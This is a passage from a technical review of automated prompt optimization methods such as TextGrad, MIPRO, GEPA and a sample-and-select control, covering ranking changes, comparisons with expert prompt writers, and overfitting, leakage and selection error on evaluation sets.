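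To measure how much the rankings changed, they used Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that keep their order and $D$ the number that swap. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and −1 if it reverses. The average was 0.23 for TextGrad and 0.36 for MIPRO. Five models form ten pairs, so an average of 0.23 means that about four of the ten swapped.

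Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that evaluators should optimize the prompt for each model before choosing a model. That is sensible advice for someone building a product, but the low tau makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. On OpenbookQA, a science quiz, four of the five models started between 95.0% and 97.4%, so small random changes could reorder them. Two of the company datasets had only 61 and 74 test questions, and the researchers ran each search only once.

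The gains were uneven. On seven of the eight datasets, TextGrad raised 27 of 35 scores and lowered five, with an average gain of 5.4 points. The eighth, MMLU, is excluded because the paper prints the same optimized scores for it as for GSM8K, apparently by mistake. One of the seven, the database task, reused its training examples in the test set. Two cases account for over 40% of the total gain. One model went from 24.6% to 73.1% at extracting data from delivery notes, where it had been returning empty values, and another went from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA. Without these two cases, the average gain was 3.3 points.

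Some of the gains came from correct answers that the metric had previously marked wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a model correctly calculated that 91 trees were left but ended its answer with "91 trees left after 10 years". The metric took the last number, 10, as the answer. The optimized prompt told the model to put its final answer at the end, and the same calculation was then marked correct. An evaluator who had read a few failed outputs could have fixed the prompt or the metric by hand.

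Random examples were a surprisingly strong baseline. On GSM8K, the five models averaged 90.5% with the original prompt plus randomly chosen examples, compared with 88.9% with MIPRO's instructions and examples. On OpenbookQA, they averaged 96.8% with random examples and 94.9% with MIPRO. The model whose low OpenbookQA score TextGrad had raised reached 97.4% with random examples alone, so fixing that score did not require searching for a better prompt.

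Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini. They tested it on 200 questions from each of six datasets, covering math, logic, everyday reasoning and facts. Their optimizer, like ProTeGi, used failed examples to rewrite the prompt and kept the versions that did best on validation questions.

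| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 74.5 |
| Instruction rewritten by the optimizer | 74.0–74.3 |
| 100 to 300 fixed examples in the prompt | 76.9–77.8 |
| Five examples similar to the question, from a pool of 100 to 300 | 75.8–78.3 |

The ranges cover three amounts of training data. More data did not improve the optimizer's average score, which stayed slightly below the original instruction's. Krazius and colleagues tested the best setting on each dataset only against the second-best settings, and found no significant differences. These tests compared the optimizer directly with the original instruction on only one dataset, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the original scored half a point higher.

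The optimizer had little chance of finding the most useful change. The seed prompts told the model to give only the answer, and the proposer had to preserve the output format, which probably ruled out chain of thought. On arithmetic questions, where reasoning usually helps most, the rewritten prompts scored 51.5% to 56.0%, compared with 54.5% for the original. The search also stopped after three rounds. The study is therefore better evidence against short, tightly constrained searches than against prompt optimization in general.

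### Contests with skilled prompt writers

Few studies compare an optimizer with a skilled prompt writer, and hardly any record how long the person worked. In most papers the "human" prompt comes from a dataset or from the researchers themselves, who have little reason to spend days on it. Lemos and colleagues report that optimized prompts scored 90.0% at directing requests to the right agent, compared with 85.0% for manual prompts, and 64.0% at judging the quality of prompts, compared with 46.2%. They do not say how experienced the writers were or how long they worked, so a weak starting prompt could explain the larger gain.

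*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) records how long Schulhoff, who had written a widely used guide to prompting, spent improving a prompt by hand. The prompt was meant to detect "entrapment", the feeling of having no way out of an unbearable situation, in posts from a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts. He had 121 labelled posts for development, and the team kept another 100 for the test. Over about 20 hours and 47 recorded steps, he raised the F1 score on the development posts from 0 to 0.53.

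DSPy then ran 16 rounds of random search over demonstrations, using the same development posts. Its best prompt contained 15 labelled examples and one with reasoning, and reached an F1 of 0.548 on the test posts. Schulhoff and colleagues report that this was much better than any of the expert's prompts on the same posts. The prompt found 95% of the posts that expressed entrapment, but only 38.5% of the posts it flagged actually expressed it.

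The expert's record shows why the manual work was slow. He accidentally pasted a background email into the prompt twice, and removing the copy lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.45. He also told the model to flag only explicit statements of entrapment. This reduced false alarms, but clinical experts later explained that people often express the feeling indirectly. DSPy's prompt did not contain that mistake, but an optimizer can make the same kind of error if the metric or labels reward it.

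The comparison involved one expert and one task, and the reported rates suggest that the test set had only about 20 positive posts. The expert and the search also seem to have used different versions of GPT-4, because the expert had switched models when the first one kept giving advice instead of a label. The result shows that a routine search can match many hours of skilled work, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that the best approach was to combine the search with human revision.

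A more recent comparison gives the search a smaller advantage. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, wrote a simple prompt and a detailed chain-of-thought prompt that followed current best practice, and optimized a third prompt with their own version of GEPA. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they used in the search:

| Prompt | Formal algebra proofs (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
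| Simple, hand-written | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| Chain of thought, hand-written | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| Seed prompt for GEPA | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| GEPA | 100.0 | 94.4 |

GEPA had the highest score on both benchmarks, but judging by the percentages, each had only 36 problems. GEPA therefore beat the careful hand-written chain-of-thought prompt by one problem on each. Compared with the simple prompt, GEPA solved five more algebra problems and the hand-written prompt solved four more.

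People still write most prompts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the makers of deployed AI agents and found that 34% wrote their prompts by hand and 45% wrote them with a language model's help. Only 9% used an optimizer. The developers interviewed preferred methods they could control and understand and that allowed quick changes. A fair test of automation would therefore compare it with a person using a language model, and record the hours spent on each approach.

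### When automation pays

Searching for a better prompt can help only if a better prompt could fix the failures. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, separate three causes of failure: missing knowledge, too little room for the output, and misunderstandings about the format or the task. They argue that prompt optimization can address only the third. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, no method got beyond the lowest scores. Each of the six methods they compared, with or without a search, solved two or three of 30 very hard exam questions.

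Prompt optimization often improves the performance of strong reasoning models only a little. With Qwen3.8-flash in reasoning mode, Yang and Li found almost no difference between minimal, hand-written and optimized prompts on three business and math tasks. On financial analysis, the minimal and hand-written prompts scored 0.667 and 0.669, and GEPA changed the score by only 0.002. But one of their own optimizers, which first changed the prompt according to fixed rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses, saw its score fall to between 0.13 and 0.17 in several runs. Most of these tests used only 20 unseen examples and very short searches, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

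GPT-6 gained much more on the financial task, even though it is also a strong model. A hand-written prompt raised its score only from 0.686 to 0.697, whereas Yang and Li report a gain of 0.14 from GEPA. The scores they print for GEPA's run, 0.704 before and 0.891 after, imply a larger gain of 0.187. GEPA received separate feedback on each part of the score and inferred some of the grading rules from it, such as a required form for the summary. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the gain to these rules and the rest to better instructions for the task.

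Automation seems most useful for tasks like this one, where the feedback supplies grading requirements that the model could not have guessed. GEPA's largest gains on other benchmarks also came on such tasks. In the chess study, by contrast, a typical comment on a wrong move was to reconsider checks, captures and threats. That advice applies to almost any position, which may be why GEPA gained two points at most. Specialist rules and unusual output formats are good candidates for a search because they too are hard to guess. If the rules exist only in the grading program, however, the optimized prompt may raise the score without improving the work.

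Weaker models and models that answer without reasoning also tend to gain more, but they need some initial ability at the task. GPT-4o Mini solved under 6% of the chess puzzles and did not improve with any of the six optimizers. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared the edits that different optimizers made. Edits that asked for step-by-step work were associated with better results on logical and sequential tasks, while edits that made the prompt more complex were associated with worse results on math and on questions that combine several facts. The analysis is observational, so optimizers may also have written longer prompts for tasks that were already going badly.

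Before running an optimizer, an evaluator can ask for reasoning if the model does not already reason, add a few random examples, and read some failed outputs to check that the metric parses answers correctly. If failures remain that a clearer prompt could fix, an automated search that costs a few dollars is easy to justify when the alternative is 20 hours of expert time. The baseline is then her improved prompt, tested on tasks that neither she nor the optimizer has used.

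## Which parts of an optimizer produce the gain

GEPA adds failure analysis and an evolving pool of candidates to the basic loop of writing, testing and selecting prompts. When GEPA beats a seed prompt, the gain could come from these additions or from trying many prompts. Running the basic loop alone shows how much of the gain it can produce without them.

### A control that only samples and selects

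Chen built such a control from the recipe of Automatic Prompt Engineer and called it Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS). In its basic form, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a few random examples from the training set.
2. Show them to a proposer model with fixed weights, which writes a prompt.
3. Run the prompt on a fixed subset of the validation tasks.
4. Keep the prompt if it beats the best one so far.

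The proposer's input never includes the target model's errors or any earlier prompt. The examples appear in the final prompt only if the proposer copies them.

Chen first compared DCPS with StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to make the proposer more likely to write the kind of prompt that scored well. DCPS ran inside StablePrompt with this training switched off. Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, was both the proposer and the target.

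| Tasks | Trained proposer (%) | DCPS (%) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification (GLUE and SuperGLUE) | 76.7 | 77.1 | −2.30 to +1.97 |
| BIG-Bench classification | 57.6 | 57.2 | −0.68 to +1.63 |
| BIG-Bench text generation | 63.0 | 60.7 | +0.15 to +4.35 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 55.9 | 54.1 | +0.99 to +2.74 |
| 24 short language tasks | 48.7 | 44.3 | +0.15 to +8.70 |

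Training the proposer made no measurable difference on classification and added two to four points elsewhere. On the short language tasks, DCPS caught up with the trained proposer, scoring 48.6%, when it made 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Chen did not test the trained proposer with 100 passes, which might have restored its lead. On the GLUE tasks, a DCPS run cost $1.93 and a StablePrompt run cost $5.96. DCPS took slightly longer but cost less because it ran on a cheaper graphics card.

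The second comparison was with GEPA, on the six benchmarks from GEPA's original tests. Each target model also served as the proposer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini: GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: DCPS | Qwen3 8B: GEPA | Qwen3 8B: DCPS | GEPA rollouts | DCPS rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.00 | 59.00 | 63.33 | 61.33 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 49.83 | 51.53 | 40.65 | 43.88 | 3,593 | 620 |
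| HoVer | 49.67 | 54.67 | 53.33 | 56.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 90.10 | 94.09 | 87.57 | 90.02 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 59.33 | 55.33 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.21 | 59.52 | 70.57 | 65.08 | 1,839 | 620 |
| **Average** | 61.14 | 61.14 | 62.46 | 62.05 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

On GPT-4.1 Mini, DCPS and GEPA both raised the average from 50.20 to 61.14. DCPS cost $7.70 per benchmark, including the final test, and GEPA cost $11.34. MIPROv2 cost $10.84 and averaged 56.85. DCPS wrote the shortest prompts. Its HotpotQA prompts had 591 tokens, compared with 2,105 for GEPA's.

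The exact tie is partly a coincidence, because it depends on the rollout budgets. With GPT-4.1 Mini, DCPS first scored 45.67 on HoVer using 620 rollouts, which would have made its average 59.6. Chen judged that budget too small and extended the run to 7,068 rollouts. A longer run also raised the HotpotQA score to 63.67, but the table keeps the shorter run's score. With both longer runs, DCPS would have averaged 61.9. On LiveBench-Math, however, more rollouts lowered the test score.

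The average also combines tasks with opposite results. On both models, GEPA led on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, while DCPS led on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. Most of these leads are a few points from single runs, so the agreement between the two models is better evidence than any one score. GEPA's six-point lead on HotpotQA is 18 of 300 questions, and the longer DCPS run cut it to four.

The audit shows that sampling and selection can produce most of GEPA's average gain, but it doesn't show which part of GEPA produces its lead on some tasks. Feedback about missing documents may explain GEPA's lead on HotpotQA, but GEPA gets the same kind of feedback on HoVer, where DCPS won with nearly the same number of rollouts.

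### Published baselines that disagree

Chen reran the seed prompts and GEPA, so his scores can be set beside those that Agrawal and colleagues published for the same models and benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Seed: Agrawal and colleagues | Seed: Chen | GEPA: Agrawal and colleagues | GEPA: Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 47.33 | 32.00 | 59.33 |
| Qwen3 8B, LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 65.01 | 51.95 | 70.57 |
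| Qwen3 8B, mean of the other four | 48.84 | 48.54 | 61.28 | 61.22 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 40.00 | 59.33 | 48.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 55.80 | 64.13 | 64.21 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, mean of the other four | 52.67 | 51.34 | 66.97 | 63.65 |

On AIME-2025, Qwen3 8B scored 20 points higher with the seed prompt in Chen's runs than in the original study, a difference that the optimizer did not cause. GEPA added about 5 points to the seed score in the original study and 12 in Chen's. Comparing the seed score from one study with the GEPA score from the other would show either a gain of 32 points or a loss of 15, depending on which study supplied which score. With the seed prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini led Qwen3 8B by 22 points in the original study but trailed it by seven in Chen's.

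Chance cannot explain a 20-point difference, because with 150 answers each score has a standard error of about four points. Easier questions or a more lenient grading program should have raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores too, but its seed scores were lower in Chen's runs on both math benchmarks. The difference therefore probably comes from how Qwen3 8B was run. A different reasoning mode or token limit would fit, since both matter most on long math problems and the scores on the other four benchmarks agree closely. Agrawal and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens of context, but Chen reports neither the limit nor the reasoning mode, so this is a guess.

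Gains measured within one study are more reliable. Averaged over six benchmarks, GEPA added 9.6 points to Qwen3 8B in the original study and 11.4 in Chen's. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it added 12.2 and 10.9. Gains on a single benchmark can still be misleading. In the FAPO tests, GPT-4.1 Mini started at 25.7% on IFBench, compared with about 48% in the other two studies, yet GEPA's final scores in all three were within about five points of each other. The lower starting score is the main reason GEPA gained 29 points in the FAPO tests and at most five in the others.

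### Does reading the failures help?

A cleaner test changes only what the proposer sees. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, did this with Qwen3.5 9B as both proposer and target, using a search modelled on GEPA. In each of 20 rounds, the proposer wrote five new versions of a prompt. In most variants, each version then ran on three training examples, and the best one that improved on its parent went on to full validation. These are five of the nine variants:

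| What the proposer saw | First selection step | Mean gain on five datasets (points) | Mean gain without LiveBench-Math (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | Scores on three examples | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of outputs | Scores on three examples | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Random mix of outputs | A model's choice, then scores | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| No examples | Scores on three examples | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No examples | None | 1.4 | 0.0 |

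Without examples, the proposer had only the current prompt and a description of the task. With the short test, this blind rewriting gained slightly more than rewriting from a random mix of outputs. Rewriting from failures alone gained the most, but almost entirely because of LiveBench-Math, where it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%, compared with 46.3% for blind rewriting. The gap is too large to be sampling error on 98 questions, but each variant ran only once per dataset, and another search might have found a different prompt. The variants also ran for equal numbers of rounds, not equal numbers of rollouts.

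Results from Melcer and colleagues also suggest that the value of feedback depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve significantly when a model only rephrased its prompt. Asking for an improved prompt, still without data, helped on science questions and arithmetic. Feedback on Claude's answers helped further on arithmetic and, when the optimizer accepted every rewrite, on logic puzzles. It had no clear advantage on the science questions.

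### Which edits help which tasks

Optimizers may also get different results because they change the text in different ways. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (May 2026) examined about 20,000 records of prompts, questions and whether the answers were correct, from five models and 11 benchmarks. The main analysis compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2, and a rougher check used another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA.

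For each pair, the researchers recorded the change in accuracy and the features that the edit added. GPT-4o rated some features from 1 to 10, and a program searched the inserted text for set phrases. The researchers then compared edits that added a feature with edits that did not, weighting the data so that both groups started from similar prompts. Four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

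| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Math | −10.3 |
| Asking for brief or simple answers | Logic | −8.3 |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant text | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
| Asking the model to monitor its own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |

The result for brief answers is the most consistent, with a similar loss on both logic datasets. A plausible cause is that a model told to be brief may skip the reasoning it needs. The math result comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. The result for redundant text is doubtful because the researchers used word count to check that rating, and longer prompts were associated with better results on the same task.

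These associations are observational, and an optimizer usually changes several things at once, so they may not reflect the effects of individual edits. Edits that mentioned step-by-step reasoning tended to go with worse math results, although this pattern did not hold after the correction. But in a small experiment, a small model solved 60% of 25 GSM8K problems when given a structured step-by-step prompt with a marked place for the answer, up from 28% before. The table is therefore more useful as a list of edits to test than as a set of rules.

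### What makes a task respond to prompts

On some tasks, no optimizer improves the score much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six methods three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored lower than the model did without optimization. But on one task, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain such differences by comparing signal with noise. Suppose $N$ prompts each get $M$ answers to one question, and prompt $n$ has a true success rate of $p_n$, with $\bar{p}$ the average over the prompts. The variance $V$ of the measured success rates is then, on average,

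$$\mathbb{E}[V] = D + \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{M}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar{p})^2$$

Here $D$ measures the real differences between prompts. The other term is noise from random variation in the answers, and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$ over the prompts. An optimizer can learn only from $D$. For 16 prompts with success rates around 70% and 100 answers each, the noise term is about 0.002. If the true rates typically lie 10 percentage points from their average, $D$ is 0.01, about five times the noise. If they typically lie one point away, $D$ is 0.0001, and which prompt scores highest is mostly luck.

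Gao and colleagues compared the differences between 16 prompts with the noise, using Qwen3 4B. The differences were larger than the noise on instruction-following tasks from IFBench's training data, but smaller on AIME 2024. Adding more AIME questions made the prompts harder to tell apart, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another, and these effects cancel in the average. Adding more instruction-following tasks didn't have this effect, because mostly the same prompts did well across them.

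The p1 method picks the few questions on which performance varies most between prompts and trains the proposer on them by reinforcement learning. Training on all 30 AIME 2024 questions raised accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 47.0% to 47.2%. Training on two selected questions raised it to 54.0%, and another selected pair gave 50.1%. With a single question, the proposer overfitted, and accuracy fell below the starting score in one of two runs. GEPA reached 46.9% with all 30 questions and did no better when the best pair served as its training or validation set.

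Selecting questions reduced the gain on IFBench. The full set of 64 training questions raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while the 16 selected questions raised it only to 37.4%. GEPA reached 39.1%.

The best AIME prompt told the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. This resembles a chain-of-thought prompt, so a person might have achieved much of the gain with a handwritten prompt. The comparison also lacks a control like DCPS that samples many prompts and keeps the one that does best on the two selected questions. Without that control, the gain may come from the choice of questions, the training of the proposer, or both.

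Prompt optimization does not always have a weak effect on AIME. In Chen's runs, GEPA added 12 points on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B. Before paying for a search, an evaluator can test how much the prompt affects scores on her own task and model. She can sample a dozen or so prompts, run each several times on the same questions, and see whether scores vary more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

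## Overfitting to the evaluation set

Even where prompts make a real difference, the winning prompt's score is usually too high. Three faults can inflate it:

- Selection error: the search tries many prompts and keeps one that was partly lucky.
- Leakage: the proposer writes the answers to particular tasks, or rules that fit only those tasks, into the prompt.
- Metric exploitation: the prompt takes advantage of a flaw in the metric or in the model that grades the answers.

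In the train example, a prompt that states "The 9:50 from Arden takes 30 minutes" would be leakage. A prompt that makes the model list every number from 1 to 100 would exploit a metric that accepts any answer containing the right number. An untouched test set exposes selection error and leakage, because luck and memorized answers do not carry over to new tasks. It does not expose metric exploitation, because the test uses the same flawed metric.

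### The luckiest of 16 prompts

Suppose 16 prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and an evaluator scores each of them on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will on average appear too good by

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the true accuracy, $n$ the number of tasks and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 prompts, $\kappa_K$ is 1.77, so the winner appears about 8.7 points too good. It scores nearly 69% in the search and 60% on new tasks.

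Testing more prompts increases the inflation, but slowly. With 1,000 prompts, $\kappa_K$ is 3.24 and the inflation is about 16 points. Using four times as many tasks halves it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias arises whenever someone compares alternatives and reports the winner's score on the same data, even if the model learns nothing from the tasks.

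In practice, all 16 prompts usually run on the same 100 tasks, which reduces the inflation. If the sample happens to contain many difficult journeys, all 16 scores fall together. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts affects which one is chosen. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 8.7 to 4.3 points. If all the prompts succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks, their scores are identical and choosing the highest adds no inflation.

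Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let $D$ be the variance of the prompts' true accuracies and $e^2$ the variance of the error specific to each prompt. If both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average prompt that should carry over to new tasks is

$$\frac{D}{D+e^2}$$

If prompts' true accuracies typically lie three points from their average and the measurement error is 4.9 points, true differences between prompts account for 27% of the variance in scores. A prompt that scored 10 points above the average would then be expected to score about 2.7 points above it on new tasks.

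An evaluator can check whether a gain is larger than chance would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* simulated the gain that would appear by chance from picking the best of several equally good prompts. On HotpotQA, GEPA fully evaluated nine candidates on 100 tasks and gained 1.3 points. Chance would typically have produced 2.6 points, so this gain is no evidence of a better prompt. On MATH-500, GEPA fully evaluated three candidates and gained 6.0 points, more than chance would produce in 95% of cases. That improvement also held up on the test set.

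### Bounds that cover every prompt

The figure of 8.7 points is an average, and a particular search may be luckier. A generalization bound limits how far off the scores can be, with a stated probability. For one prompt chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $K$ prompts, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the union bound:

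$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 16 prompts, 100 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 18 points, so all 16 scores are within 18 points of the true accuracies with at least 95% probability, however strongly their errors are correlated. Reducing the bound to five points would take about 1,300 tasks.

The bound assumes that the 16 prompts were chosen before any validation results were available. In an adaptive search, earlier results influence later prompts, so the bound has to cover every prompt the search might have produced. Suppose the proposer is told only whether each prompt beat the best one so far. With two possible results for each of 16 prompts, the search could have produced about 65,000 different prompts. Using that number for $K$ raises the bound from 18 to 27 points. If the proposer receives exact scores, the number of possible prompts is larger,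 and if it has access to the validation tasks and their answers, counting possible prompts this way gives no useful bound.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) traces this problem to 2015 work on adaptive data analysis, which showed that optimizing against a held-out set destroys its statistical guarantees. That work also proposed ways to restore those guarantees, broadly by releasing less information about the set at each step.

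Another approach is to stop treating all prompts alike. The union bound gives each of the $K$ prompts an equal share of the permitted failure probability. PAC-Bayes bounds can instead give large shares to prompts that seem natural before anyone looks at the data, and tiny shares to strange ones. A language model can set these shares, because it assigns a probability $P(p)$ to any text $p$. For a single chosen prompt, one version of the bound is

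$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}(p)$ is the error rate on the $n$ tasks used in the search and $R(p)$ the error rate on new ones. The term $-\ln P(p)$ takes the place of $\ln K$. The bound covers all possible prompts at once, so it remains valid however the search arrived at its choice, provided that the probabilities do not depend on those $n$ tasks.

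In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tightened the bound by first giving the language model an introduction that described what the prompt was for. They searched for the prompt with the lowest bound, using a few hundred online comments that Gemini 2.0 Flash had to classify as hate speech or not. With no introduction, the search returned "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" and the bound on the error rate was 88%. With an introduction that mentioned hate speech detection, it returned "Is this hate speech?" and the bound was 47%. The language model assigned "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about one in 36 million given the introduction, and assigned the other question a probability of about one in $2 \times 10^{19}$ without one.

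Part of the improvement came from testing the second prompt on more examples. With equal numbers of examples, the bounds would have been 73% and 47%. The second prompt's error rate on the test set was 11%, so a bound of 47% is still far too loose for reporting a score, but it helps explain why searches over an enormous number of possible prompts don't always overfit badly, since the prompts they find tend to be ordinary sentences about the task.

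### How large selection error is in practice

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured selection error by scoring prompts on 600 tasks that the search never used. In their main experiment, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions at a time and keeping the best if it beat the current one. When the search reused the same 16 selection tasks throughout, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than on the unseen tasks. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

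One reason for the large error is that most rewrites made the instruction worse. After the first round, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. A rewrite that is truly worse by one standard error will still score higher 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain is on average 1.5 standard errors too high. A search that mostly proposes bad rewrites therefore accepts many that scored higher only by chance.

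Hu and Tang also ran GEPA five times on each of three tasks, with Qwen3.5 4B as the target model and only 16 validation tasks. TREC involves sorting questions by type, and Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' messages by topic.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation tasks (points) | Gain on 600 unseen tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

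With 256 validation tasks, the apparent and true gains differed by at most three points. The difference can be most misleading when the starting prompt is already good. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompt and used 16 validation tasks, it appeared to gain another 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not lead to better prompts. On TREC, the true gains were 18.5 points with 16 validation tasks and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set let GEPA test about ten times as many candidates for the same budget, which apparently made up for the noisier selection. MIPROv2, which chose from much the same instructions both times, gained 5.8 points with 16 tasks and 11.4 with 256. An evaluator who only wants a good prompt may therefore do well with a small validation set, as long as she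 does not report the prompt's score on that set.

Selection error can also be small. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and optimizer. Only part of this gap is selection error, because the reference assumes a user who picks from the shortlisted prompts almost at random. A prompt that scores 10 points higher is only about 11% more likely to be picked. Choosing the winner on half the questions and scoring it on the other half gives a cleaner comparison. The winning prompt's score on all the questions was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above the average score from this method.

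Even a small error can reverse a conclusion. In one of these comparisons, GLM-4's best prompt appeared to beat the default prompt, 25.7% to 25.5%, but it scored 24.8% when it was chosen on one set of questions and tested on another.

Very small validation sets can fail to separate prompts of quite different quality. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different roles discussed whether the evidence supplied supported a claim. Ji used a search modelled on GEPA to rewrite the prompts for these roles. Two of the resulting versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original. On 120 unseen examples, one scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%. The original scored 53.33%, so only one still beat it. The standard error on 24 examples is about 10 points, so the tie provided almost no evidence that the two versions were equally good.

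The larger set can also mislead when it is used to choose the best version. Ji compared seven versions with the original on the 120 examples. The best version's gain of 5.8 points had a p-value of 0.016 on its own, but about 0.11 after correction for the seven comparisons. On a second set of 120 examples, that version gained 5.0 points, which is better evidence because Ji had chosen it before testing it on that set.

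### Leakage through feedback

A proposer needs to see some tasks and answers to analyse failures, and it can copy what it sees. The usual protection is to hide the validation tasks from it. Agrawal and colleagues let optimizers use the validation scores but restricted their access to the content of the validation tasks.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested what happens when this protection fails completely. The task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law. With the seed prompt, the target model got 44 of 64 test examples right, or 68.8%. GPT-5 then rewrote the prompt, which raised the score to 73.4% when GPT-5 saw only 30 training examples and to 95.3% when it also received the test examples as feedback.

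This was one run of an early version of their optimizer, and the additional examples may also have taught GPT-5 something general about hearsay. But a gain of 17 answers instead of three shows how much test feedback can distort a score. An evaluator who reads the test failures and asks the proposer to fix them leaks information about the answers, even without pasting the test set into the prompt.

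In their main study, they kept the test examples separate and recorded which answers changed. They used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two older models, in at most three rounds. An answer is "fixed" if it was wrong with the seed prompt and right with the new one, and "broken" if it was right and became wrong.

| Benchmark and target model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) | Fixed | Broken | Test examples |
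|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 38 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 | 38 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 42 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 | 42 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 49 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 | 393 |
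| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 | 393 |

In the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, counting each MMLU subject as a separate run, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test. From the second round on, GPT-5 received the validation examples, so leakage and selection error may both have contributed to the difference.

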